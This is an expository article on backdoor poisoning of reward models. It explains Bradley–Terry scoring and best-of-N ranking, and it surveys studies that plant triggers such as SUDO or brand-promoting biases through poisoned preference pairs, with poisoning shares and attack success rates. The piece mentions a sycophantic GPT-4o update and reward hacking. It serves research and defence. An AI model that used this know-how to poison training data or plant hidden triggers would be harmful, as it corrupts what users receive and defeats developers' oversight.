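# Backdoor attacks on reward models and how they change the ranking of candidate answers

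## How reward models score and rank answers, and who could corrupt them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how well people would like that answer. Chatbot developers can generate several answers to a user's question and show only the one with the highest score, or they can train the chatbot to write answers that score well. In both cases, the reward model stands in for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read everything a language model writes.

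Reward models learn from records of human choices. An attacker who corrupts a small part of those records can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that leaves most scores roughly unchanged but raises the scores of certain answers when some condition holds. The condition may be a secret word in the prompt or a feature of the answer, such as praise for a particular company. Much of the core research on these attacks dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by 2026 standards.

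### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that somebody preferred. Research on backdoors often uses two public collections of these pairs. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, records the choices of paid workers who wrote a prompt, read two answers from a language model and picked one. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has no paid annotators and derives its 349,000 training pairs from up- and down-votes on Reddit.

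Preference labels are more subjective than the labels in, say, a mathematics dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and on which reasonable annotators may disagree. A malicious label can therefore pass for an honest difference of opinion.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

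P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the label favours A, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

averaged over all the pairs. Some values, with natural logarithms:

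| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that A beats B | Loss if the label favours A | Loss if the label favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

In the bottom row, the network already scores A three points above B, so a label that agrees with this ranking barely changes the score difference. A label that contradicts it pulls on the difference about twenty times as hard, even when that label is dishonest, because the loss has no term for honesty.

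These formulas use only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no probability. A score of 2.4 has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. An attacker therefore has to change how those answers compare with each other.

Reward models are usually tested by pairwise accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. Accuracy on unpoisoned pairs is called clean accuracy. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, got 73% with a reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B, using the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, got about 72% on the helpfulness part and 73% on SHP with a reward model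 built on FLAN-T5 XL. Even without an attack, these models contradict the human label in more than a quarter of pairs.

### Ranking candidates with best-of-N

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N. It runs as follows:

1. The language model generates N answers to one prompt. Because generation involves chance, the answers differ. These are the candidates.
2. The reward model scores each candidate separately.
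3. The system sorts the candidates by score.
4. It keeps the top one and discards the rest.

Suppose a reward model scores four candidate answers 1.9, 0.4, 2.0 and −0.7. Best-of-N always returns the third, even though its 0.1 lead means, under the Bradley–Terry model, only a 52% chance that people would prefer it to the first. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant leaves the selection unchanged. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a small change to one score can decide which answer the user reads.

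When a company uses best-of-N to answer users, the language model doesn't change, so *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, classes best-of-N as an inference-time method. A corrupted reward model then affects only the answers it ranks, and replacing it ends the problem. Developers can also use the same ranking to produce training data, by collecting the top candidate for each of many prompts and training the language model to imitate them. Baumgärtner and colleagues did three rounds of this with 32 candidates per prompt. In training, a bad ranking changes the language model, and the change remains after the reward model is replaced.

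### Where the scores enter training

Training on human preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against that reward model.

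Supervised fine-tuning produces the starting model by training a language model to imitate example answers. This step uses no scores unless a reward model helped pick the examples. However, the examples may come from the preference pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the same data that trained their reward model, so a poisoned pair could affect the final system through both fine-tuning and the reward model.

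Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the scores directly. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. To limit drift, the method subtracts a penalty. In the version that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, set out, the policy maximizes r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π₀ is the same probability before PPO began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. (Their full objective has a further, optional term.)

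Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. An attacker therefore has no separate score to corrupt, but any poisoned pairs affect the policy directly.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines poisoning as any attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which ordinary performance measurements usually expose. A backdoor, by contrast, is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only under a chosen condition. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 attack called BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked.

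Rando and Tramèr state the attacker's goal as two inequalities. The harmless answer should score higher than the harmful one on a normal prompt, but lower when a secret word, called the trigger, is added to the prompt. Anyone who tests the reward model without the trigger sees it working normally.

Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted answers that mention a chosen company or group in a chosen tone to score well on any prompt. They used no trigger, so the condition is this feature of the answer, called the target property. The attack fits the definition of a backdoor well enough, because a reward model reads the prompt and the answer together and either can contain a planted pattern.

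Backdoors differ from reward hacking, in which optimization exploits a flaw in the reward model that nobody planted. Best-of-N is prone to reward hacking because more candidates mean more chances for a scoring error. Sriraman and Block describe how, with a large number of candidates, it selects answers with high predicted reward but low real quality.

A reward signal can go wrong without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

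Baumgärtner and colleagues relate their attack to reward hacking, in which training exploits a shortcut in the scores. In their attack, an adversary has put the shortcut there on purpose. A backdoor without a trigger can be hard to tell apart from ordinary reward hacking from the outside, because in both cases the reward model ranks some answers higher than it should. A backdoor with a trigger, however, can stay inactive through any amount of optimization on prompts that lack the secret word.

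### Who could plant one

What an attacker can do depends on which part of the process they control.

An annotator controls labels and sometimes prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, a worker hired to make a chatbot safer writes prompts that contain the trigger, receives two answers from the model and marks the more harmful one as better. The worker cannot write the answers or label what the policy produces later, during PPO, because the reward model scores those outputs. In HH-RLHF, the same person chose the prompt and ranked the answers, which helps this attacker. Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting the two jobs between different people as a possible improvement. They simulated the annotator by altering pairs in the published dataset, because collecting new human labels would have cost too much.

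A contributor to a public dataset has more control over the content. *Best-of-Venom* describes such an attacker, who can add whole preference pairs, including the answers, but cannot control how developers use the data. The additions must be small relative to the original dataset to avoid notice. The motive can be mundane; Baumgärtner and colleagues imagine a marketing team that wants a chatbot to speak well of its products and badly of a competitor's.

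A malicious publisher could train a reward model with a backdoor and offer it for download. The publisher can poison any amount of the training data, and the people who download the model may never see those data. NIST warns about malicious third-party models in general and cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived later fine-tuning by users. Researchers do build on downloaded reward models. *PerSPL* (2026), on personalized preferences, takes its internal representations of text from the published model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used another, FsfairX, to score both answers in every pair of several preference datasets, and released the scores with the data. A backdoor in a reward model used to score datasets this way could affect which pairs other people keep for training.

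An attacker could also corrupt a reward model through the software used to train it. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built a platform that searches a user's clean preference data for a chosen topic and silently swaps the labels on those pairs. They note that TRL, a popular open-source library for this kind of training, has had more than 8 million downloads, but they do not allege that anyone has tampered with it.

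### How realistic the access is

Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in reward models built on GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B but doubted that anyone could do the same in practice, because an attacker would have to manipulate the training data and "most institutions meticulously select and safeguard their data". NIST partly agrees, calling poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require some control over training.

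The objection has force against an outsider who hopes to reach a company's private annotations, but it is much weaker for public data, which even large developers mix with their own. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the reward models for Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, learned from Meta's own annotations together with HH-RLHF, SHP and other public sets, which Meta used at first while its own data came in. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs that combined open-source and in-house data. About 40,000 of them came from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public set released earlier that year. NVIDIA produced that set too, using human annotators, so public data is not always written by strangers.

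Other collections combine data from more sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. One poisoned source could therefore reach many reward models that look independent. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of the RLHFlow mixture, which include 115,396 pairs from HH-RLHF and 93,301 from SHP, together about a quarter of the mixture. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned versions of both datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) still uses HH-RLHF.

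Some data also come from users, such as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal and the 12,000 social-media comparisons that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes in its training data. Those comparisons come from a project that uses upvote counts as labels. Anyone with an account can click or vote, though shifting an aggregate takes more than one click. None of the real poisoning incidents that NIST lists was an attack on a reward model, but all of them exploited systems that kept learning from what the public sent them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

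Developers also filter the data they collect. Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million of their 40 million pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), which draws on four public sources, used a large language model to judge each pair again and discarded those where its verdict contradicted the label. Such a filter should remove many crude poisoned pairs, in which the preferred answer is plainly the worse one. It is less likely to catch pairs in which the attacker's answer is good but also praises the company the attacker wants to promote. The poisoned answers in *Best-of-Venom* were close to this second kind, because they resembled the originals in wording and meaning.

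## How poisoned comparisons plant a backdoor in the reward model

An attacker who gets poisoned pairs past the filters can influence the scores only through training. The network trains on these pairs with the same loss as on all the others, and the attack works only if the network fits them by learning a hidden rule.

Researchers have published two main backdoor designs. One uses a trigger in the prompt to reverse the reward model's usual preference, and the other makes the model reward answers that have a target property.

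### Reversing the preference with a trigger

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with film reviews in *BadGPT*. Each prompt contained a review and asked whether it was positive or negative. The attackers wanted the reward model to score the wrong answer higher whenever the prompt contained the trigger, the meaningless string "cf". They poisoned 10% of their training data, or up to 5,000 of 50,000 examples. The reward model, built on the small language model DistilBERT, reached an attack success rate of 97.2%, which appears to be the share of triggered reviews on which the wrong answer scored higher. Its clean accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 92.7% without the attack.

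This was an easy case. Every question had one right answer out of two, and the attacker controlled the whole training process and handed the victim a finished reward model. Rando and Tramèr took on a harder one, in which the prompts are open-ended harmful requests and the attacker is one annotator among many. With x for the prompt, the attacker's two inequalities are

r(x, harmless answer) > r(x, harmful answer)

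r(x + trigger, harmless answer) < r(x + trigger, harmful answer).

To simulate the annotator, they took random pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, added the word SUDO to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. They left the answers unchanged.

With 5% of the training pairs poisoned (about 2,100), a reward model built on LLaMA-2 7B picked the harmless answer in 74.4% of ordinary test pairs. Adding the word SUDO to the same prompts lowered that figure to 28.2%. In a model trained without poison, the word barely changed accuracy, which was 73.1% without it and 73.3% with it.

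With the trigger, the model ranked the harmless answer first in only 28.2% of pairs. Random ranking would have given about 50%, and reversing every one of its normal rankings would have given 25.6%. The trigger therefore reversed the model's usual preference for harmless answers. The most likely explanation is that the backdoor reuses what the model has already learned about harm but reverses its effect on the score.

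### Rewarding a property of the answer

Shen and colleagues tried the simplest version of the second design as a side experiment in 2023. They put a fixed word or sentence at the start of an answer and labelled that answer as preferred. The paper calls this marker a trigger, but it works as a target property because it is in the answer, not the prompt. They did this to 1% of the training data (the paper gives no counts) in four datasets covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases.

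When the marker was added to test answers that people had rejected, those answers won an average of 85.5% to 89.7% of pairs across the datasets, depending on the marker and the model. Average clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points in the GPT-2 reward models and by less than one point in those built on LLaMA-7B.

Anyone who reads the data can spot a sentence that repeatedly appears at the start of winning answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose something more natural, a mention of a named company or group (the target) in a chosen tone. The tone complicates the design, because a company that wants a chatbot to praise its products doesn't benefit if the chatbot also insults them. The researchers therefore mixed three kinds of poisoned pair. A "contrast" answer mentions the target in the opposite tone.

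| Kind of pair | Labelled better | Labelled worse | Added to HH-RLHF | Added to SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison vs rejected | Mention in the wanted tone | Answer rejected in the original data | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Poison vs contrast | Mention in the wanted tone | Mention in the opposite tone | 500 | 750 |
| Rejected vs contrast | Answer rejected in the original data | Mention in the opposite tone | 500 | 750 |

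The 2,000 pairs made up 4.6% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and the 3,500 pairs made up 1.0% of the much larger SHP. Google's PaLM 2, a language model, wrote the poisoned and contrast answers as variations on answers that people had preferred. The attacker wants neither answer in the rejected-vs-contrast pairs. These pairs are meant to make an unwelcome mention of the company score even lower than a poor answer that leaves the company out.

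### A toy example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a reward model computes its score as

r(x, A) = q(x, A) + b·m(A),

where q is the quality of the answer, m(A) is 1 if the answer has the target property and 0 if it does not, and b is a number that training can adjust. When the label favours A over B, training tries to increase the difference

q(x, A) − q(x, B) + b·(m(A) − m(B)).

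Only pairs in which exactly one answer has the property can raise or lower b, because the last term is zero when both answers have it or neither does.

Suppose there are 10,000 clean pairs. The property is rare, so only 20 of them have it in exactly one answer, and people preferred that answer in 10 of the 20. Because these preferences are evenly split, training doesn't reward the property, and b stays at 0. The attacker then adds 100 pairs, a poisoning share of about 1%, in which the answer with the property is always marked as preferred. For simplicity, assume the two answers are equally good in all 120 of these pairs. The answer with the property is now preferred in 110 of the 120. Training adjusts b until the predicted probability matches this proportion, so σ(b) = 110/120 and b = 2.4.

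An ordinary answer now has to be at least 2.4 points better than a marked one to beat it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2.4-point gap means people would pick the better answer about 92% of the time. Accuracy on the clean pairs barely changes, because the new term alters the score difference in only 20 of the 10,000 pairs. At worst, the model now misjudges the 10 pairs in which people rejected the marked answer, which lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

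Only 20 clean pairs, rather than all 10,000, counteracted the effect of the 100 poisoned pairs on b. A small share of poisoned pairs can therefore have a large effect, and the share alone is a poor guide to the danger. If the property were common in the clean data, thousands of clean comparisons would limit how far the poisoned pairs could shift b.

A trigger in the prompt must do more than add a bonus to the score. Let h(A) be the harmfulness of answer A, from 0 to 1, and let t(x) be 1 if prompt x contains the trigger and 0 if not. A safe reward model subtracts a·h(A) from the score. If the attack only taught it to add a bonus c·t(x), both answers to a prompt would receive the same bonus, which would cancel out of the difference between their scores. The ranking would stay the same, and the model would never learn the bonus in training.

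To reverse the ranking, the trigger has to change how much harm counts. This requires a term that multiplies the two, called an interaction:

r(x, A) = −a·h(A) + d·t(x)·h(A).

A fully harmless answer now beats a fully harmful one by a points without the trigger and by a − d points with it. If d is larger than a, the order flips. With a = 2, c = 4 and d = 5, the scores are:

| Case | Harmless answer | Harmful answer | Harmless minus harmful |
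|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Trigger, bonus only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Trigger, interaction | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so they cannot change d. They keep a unchanged, which is why the model still behaves normally without the trigger.

A transformer reads the prompt and the answer as one text, so a real reward model can learn interactions of this sort even without separate components for quality, harm and triggers. Measurements by Rando and Tramèr suggest that their poisoned models did. For each test pair, they measured how much higher the model scored the harmless answer than the harmful one, both without the trigger and with it. In a clean reward model, these two leads were positively correlated. In the poisoned models the correlation was negative, and it became more negative as they added poison. With the trigger, these models tended to favour the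 harmful answer most strongly in the pairs where they had most strongly favoured the harmless one without it.

The trigger seems to act more like multiplication by a negative number than like a fixed bonus for harmful answers. The interaction term acts the same way when harm comes in degrees. A fixed bonus would not produce this pattern, because it would shift every lead by about the same amount and leave the correlation positive.

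### What the poisoned reward models preferred

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested their design on six targets: Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. Using two tones and two datasets for each target, they trained 24 poisoned reward models, all built on the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XL. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the answer named first got the higher score, averaged over targets and tones.

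| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean model | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean model | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred vs rejected answer (clean accuracy) | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Poisoned vs preferred answer | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| Poisoned answer vs opposite tone | 49.7% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 91.7% |
| Preferred answer vs opposite tone | 77.8% | 78.7% | 35.3% | 70.9% |

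As in the toy example, clean accuracy did not change. The main result is in the second row, which compares the attacker's answer with the answer that people originally preferred. The training data contained no such comparison, but both kinds of answer appeared there as winners over rejected answers. The test therefore measures whether the planted preference outweighs the ordinary one, and it did in almost nine out of ten pairs.

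The attack succeeded about equally often on both datasets, but compared with clean models, poisoning raised the attacker's success by 66 points on HH-RLHF and only 25 on SHP. The increase on SHP was smaller because an unpoisoned reward model already scored PaLM 2's rewritten answers above the Reddit originals in most pairs. The 89.8% success rate on SHP therefore partly reflects a preference that existed before poisoning.

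Tone also affected the attack's success, at least on HH-RLHF. Poisoned answers won 95.2% of the time when the attacker wanted praise and 80.4% when the attacker wanted criticism. The target cannot explain the gap, since Coca-Cola had both the highest rate (97.0%, for praise) and the lowest (71.4%, for criticism). A plausible reason is that the clean model ranked critical mentions above the preferred answer less often (13.9% of pairs, against 30.5% for favourable mentions), so poisoning had more rankings to reverse. On SHP, the clean model had no such bias against criticism, and the win rates for the two tones were within three points of each other after poisoning.

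### What they had learned

A reward model that gives high scores to favourable mentions of Coca-Cola might be rewarding favourable mentions specifically, any mention of Coca-Cola, any mention of a soft drink, or longer answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran further tests that help to distinguish these possibilities.

In one experiment, they left out both kinds of contrasting pair and trained only on wanted mentions against rejected answers (1,000 pairs for HH-RLHF and 2,000 for SHP). Poisoned answers then beat the preferred ones in 99.6% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 98.1% on SHP. However, mentions in the wrong tone also won, so an attacker who wanted praise for a company would have got a reward model that also scored insults to it highly. The originally preferred answer beat an opposite-tone mention in only 0.6% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 2.0% on SHP.

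The toy example explains this if the bonus has two parts. Any mention of the company earns b, the wanted tone adds c, and the opposite tone subtracts c. A mention in the wanted tone then earns b + c, and one in the opposite tone earns b − c. When every poisoned pair compares a mention in the wanted tone with no mention, the data push up the sum b + c but don't determine how it is split between b and c. The network put nearly all of it into b, probably because a name is easier to detect than a tone.

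Contrasting pairs determine how the reward model divides credit between the company's name (b) and the tone (c). The scores of a wanted and an unwanted mention differ by 2c, so the name cancels out and only tone can explain the label. An unwanted mention has a net effect of b − c, and pairs that rank a rejected answer above such a mention push this value down, if possible below zero. With these pairs included, the preferred answer beat an opposite-tone mention in 78.7% and 70.9% of pairs.

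Some failures don't show in the averages. In the SHP model meant to favour praise for Coca-Cola, hostile mentions of the company scored higher than the preferred answer in 77% of pairs, despite the contrasting data. The same happened in 65% of pairs for the model meant to favour praise for Pfizer.

Another test replaced the target with something similar: Pepsi for Coca-Cola, Merck for Pfizer, BP for Shell. If the model had learned only the name, the bonus should have vanished. The altered answers beat the preferred ones in 63.8% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP, down from 87.8% and 89.8%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that the reward models are sensitive to the particular target. That is true, but a good part of the preference survived the swap, especially on HH-RLHF, where a clean model had scored the original poisoned answers above the preferred ones in only 22.2% of pairs. (The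 paper does not report how a clean model scores the swapped answers, so an exact division is impossible.)

How much of the effect survived a change of name depended on the pair of names. When "migrants" replaced its near-synonym "refugees" in favourable mentions, the figure on HH-RLHF fell only from 95.4% to 91.4%. When the Colombian guerrilla group FARC replaced Antifa in critical mentions, it fell from 82.8% to 37.2%. The planted preference seems to have extended to related names and contexts while remaining strongest for the one the attacker chose. An attack meant to promote one company might therefore also promote its competitor.

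Length is the other possible explanation, because reward models are known to favour longer answers and it is hard to mention a company in a short reply without adding words. A rule that always picks the longer answer would choose the poisoned answer over the preferred one in 76.8% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 56.8% on SHP. Length therefore leaves most of the effect on SHP unexplained. On HH-RLHF, the rule comes within 11 points of the poisoned model, which seems to cast more doubt on the claim that the model had learned the target.

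Two other results are evidence against length as the main explanation. Swapping one brand name for another, such as Coca-Cola for Pepsi, barely changes the length of an answer, but such swaps cut the preference on HH-RLHF by 24 points, to well below what the length rule would give. The length rule also does no better than chance (47.4%) at choosing between wanted and unwanted mentions, while the poisoned models picked the wanted tone in 91.9% of pairs. Length probably helped the attack on HH-RLHF but wasn't the main thing the models learned.

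### How far a planted preference spreads

In the entity swap, a preference spreads to cases that the attacker did not train. Depending on the design, this can spoil an attack or make it much more powerful.

Rando and Tramèr repeated their attack with six other strings, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and a nonsense word, and each worked about as well as SUDO. An attacker can therefore choose almost any trigger, and a defender cannot rely on a list of suspicious words. They tested each reward model with the same string it had trained on, so the results give no evidence that a model poisoned with one string would respond to another.

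The topic of the prompt limited the backdoor less. When they poisoned only pairs about murder, at a share of 5%, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from the general test set fell to 29.2%, compared with 28.2% for random poisoning at the same share. The reversal learned on murder evidently carried over to other kinds of harm, as one would expect if the trigger flips a general judgment of harmfulness that the model already has.

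In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor that activates when a violent request comes with an expression of anger, in any wording, instead of a fixed string. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry remarks. They put some of these into poisoned pairs built from HH-RLHF and kept others for testing. Most of their experiments used DPO, so there was no separate reward model, and they measured the attack success rate as the percentage of the policy's answers that GPT-4.1 judged harmful.

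On Llama-3.1-8B, angry remarks absent from training succeeded in 71.7% of cases when 1% of the pairs (roughly 425) were poisoned, and in 85.6% when 10% (roughly 4,250) were. Angry remarks on topics absent from the training data succeeded about as often, at 71.8% and 86.9%, so the policy had learned to respond to anger in general more than to a list of phrases.

These rates should be compared with a baseline, because the same policies also gave harmful answers to 24–28% of normal prompts. A stricter baseline is a policy poisoned with SUDO, which was not trained to react to anger in particular. Given the unseen angry remarks, it produced harmful answers in 47.8% of cases at the 1% share and 51.2% at the 10% share. Compared with that policy, training on varied expressions of anger raised the rate by about 24 points at the 1% share and 34 points at the 10% share.

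Dutta and colleagues also ran the attack with PPO, which does use a reward model. On Llama-3.2-3B, unseen remarks succeeded in 65.5% of cases at the 1% share and 75.4% at the 10% share, against 43.7% and 49.4% for SUDO. Either the reward model passed on a preference that covered new wordings, or the policy generalized by itself during training. Dutta and colleagues report the policy's answers but not the reward model's scores, so it is unclear which happened.

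The widest spread so far comes from a study that used no trigger. Emergent misalignment is an effect in language models where training on one narrow kind of harmful example leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for it in reward models. They tested two strong public models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which are based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and were originally trained on 26 million pairs.

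They gave each model a short extra round of training on 1,000 poisoned pairs from a single domain, either medical or financial advice. In every pair, the label favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers, sports and home safety. A different language model had written the test pairs, so that a preference for a writing style could not be mistaken for a preference about content.

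Before the extra training, neither model scored the harmful advice higher in any pair. The Llama-based model scored it higher in 87.6% of pairs after training on medical advice and in 97.6% after training on financial advice. The figures for the Qwen-based model were 91.5% and 95.7%. The effect spread least from medicine to relationships, at 55% in the Llama-based model.

A control experiment used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as preferred. These pairs also raised the preference for harmful advice, but only to 9.5% in the Llama-based model and 7.3% in the Qwen-based one. The content of the poisoned pairs therefore accounts for most of the effect. The control was not perfectly harmless because its polite answers tended to be vaguer than the others, which may have made them slightly more similar to the bad advice.

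How could 1,000 pairs overturn a preference that 26 million had built? Puri and Prakash looked inside the models. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers at the final word, and the score is a weighted sum of that list. The extra training hardly touched the weights. It changed the lists, in two stages:

1. The lists for sound and harmful answers became much more alike. In the Llama-based model, sound advice had begun with an average lead of 37 points. After 10 of 63 training steps the lead was down to 8 or 9, but the order was still right in more than 90% of pairs.
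2. A small further shift then moved harmful answers ahead, by 2.6 points on average after medical training and 3.6 after financial training.

The politeness control also went through the first stage, ending with sound advice 3 points ahead, but it did not go through the second. A short round of narrow training therefore seems to shrink the old preference whatever the data contain, after which a weak push is enough to reverse it. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the shrinking is necessary for the reversal.

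The new preference was broad, but it was not a general preference for harmful answers. On open-ended questions that had little to do with practical advice, the Llama-based model favoured the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. The rate was high for a question about a husband (69% and 90%) and close to zero for one about historical figures. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the same models lost 6.6 to 11 points of accuracy but still got at least 85% right. Their overall RewardBench 2 scores fell by about 5 points, which a developer could easily attribute to side effects of fine-tuning.

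Reward models were also easier to shift toward harmful answers than the language models they were built from. Puri and Prakash trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same 1,000 pairs, and its preference for the harmful answers rose from 24.8% to between 66.8% and 71.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers instead raised it to about 55%. Qwen3-8B's preference rose even less under DPO, from 22.5% to about 30%.

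A few dozen well-chosen test pairs would expose this attack, because the models favour harmful advice on ordinary prompts. Rando and Tramèr's models, by contrast, behave normally until someone uses the trigger. Training only on poisoned pairs also suits a malicious publisher better than an annotator who supplies a few percent of the data. The result is still relevant to both designs. An attacker may not need examples from every domain where the backdoor is supposed to work, and filtering bad medical advice out of a dataset may also keep the model from favouring bad financial advice.

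## How a poisoned reward model moves an answer to the top of the candidates

Best-of-N returns only the top-scoring candidate, so the attacker gains nothing from an answer that ranks second. Call a candidate "marked" if it has the property the attacker wants, such as praise of a company, or harmful content when the prompt contains a trigger. A marked answer reaches the user only if the language model writes at least one among its N candidates and the reward model scores it above all the unmarked ones. A backdoor in the reward model affects only the second condition.

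### At least one candidate must have the property

Let p be the chance that any single candidate is marked. All N candidates lack the property with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one has it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance that one candidate is marked (p) | N = 4 | N = 32 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 15% | 72% |
| 2% | 8% | 48% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 81% | over 99.9% |

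These figures are upper limits on what the reward model can do. If the language model writes a marked answer once in 200 tries, even a perfect backdoor can rank one first for only 15% of prompts when N is 32.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent and that p is the same for every prompt. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the system samples each candidate separately, but p varies between prompts. A chatbot is much more likely to mention Coca-Cola when asked about soft drinks than when asked about tax. Suppose p is 20% for a tenth of the prompts and zero for the rest. The average is still 2%, but only 10% of prompts get a marked candidate among 32, compared with 48% if p were constant.

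Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper bound. They were studying how often a model finds a correct answer in repeated attempts, but the same mathematics applies to any property of an answer.

Variation between prompts also weakens the effect of a larger N. For one prompt, the chance that no candidate has the property shrinks exponentially as candidates are added. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average over many prompts can improve much more slowly, following a power law, if enough prompts have very low success rates. They found this pattern in mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to break chatbots' safety training with 159 harmful prompts, except on Llama 3 8B, where every prompt eventually worked. Going from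 32 to 256 candidates may therefore help an attacker less than the table suggests.

An attacker who can corrupt only the reward model cannot change p, the chance that the clean language model produces a marked answer. That chance may be high enough if the target is a common brand, but it is a serious obstacle if the target is harmful content that the model nearly always refuses to produce. Baumgärtner and colleagues also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, where the poisoned answers made up 2.3% of the examples for HH-RLHF (1,000 answers) and 5.1% for SHP (2,000 answers). If the language model had reproduced them at those rates on every prompt, 53% of prompts for HH-RLHF and 81% for SHP would have had at least one marked answer among 32 candidates.

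### A high win rate in pairs does not guarantee first place

A marked answer's pairwise win rate doesn't determine how often it ranks first, because that also depends on how its losses are spread over the prompts. Suppose each prompt has 31 other candidates. If the marked answer scores higher than exactly 30 of them on every prompt, its pairwise win rate is 96.8%, but it never ranks first. If it scores higher than all 31 on 96.8% of prompts and none on the rest, its pairwise win rate is the same, but it ranks first on 96.8% of prompts.

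Ordinary reward models pick the right answer from a pair much more often than they rank it first among four. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles and prompts that each suit only one answer in the set. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer in 70% of pairs but ranked it first among the four in only 49% of cases. Some of that drop comes from having more answers to choose from. As *RewardBench 2* points out, random guessing is right 50% of the time with two answers and 25% with four.

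To estimate the gap for a backdoor, one can use an idealised model with four assumptions:

1. Exactly one of the N candidates is marked.
2. The scores of the unmarked candidates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
3. The marked candidate's score follows the same curve, shifted upward by d standard deviations.
4. All the scores are independent.

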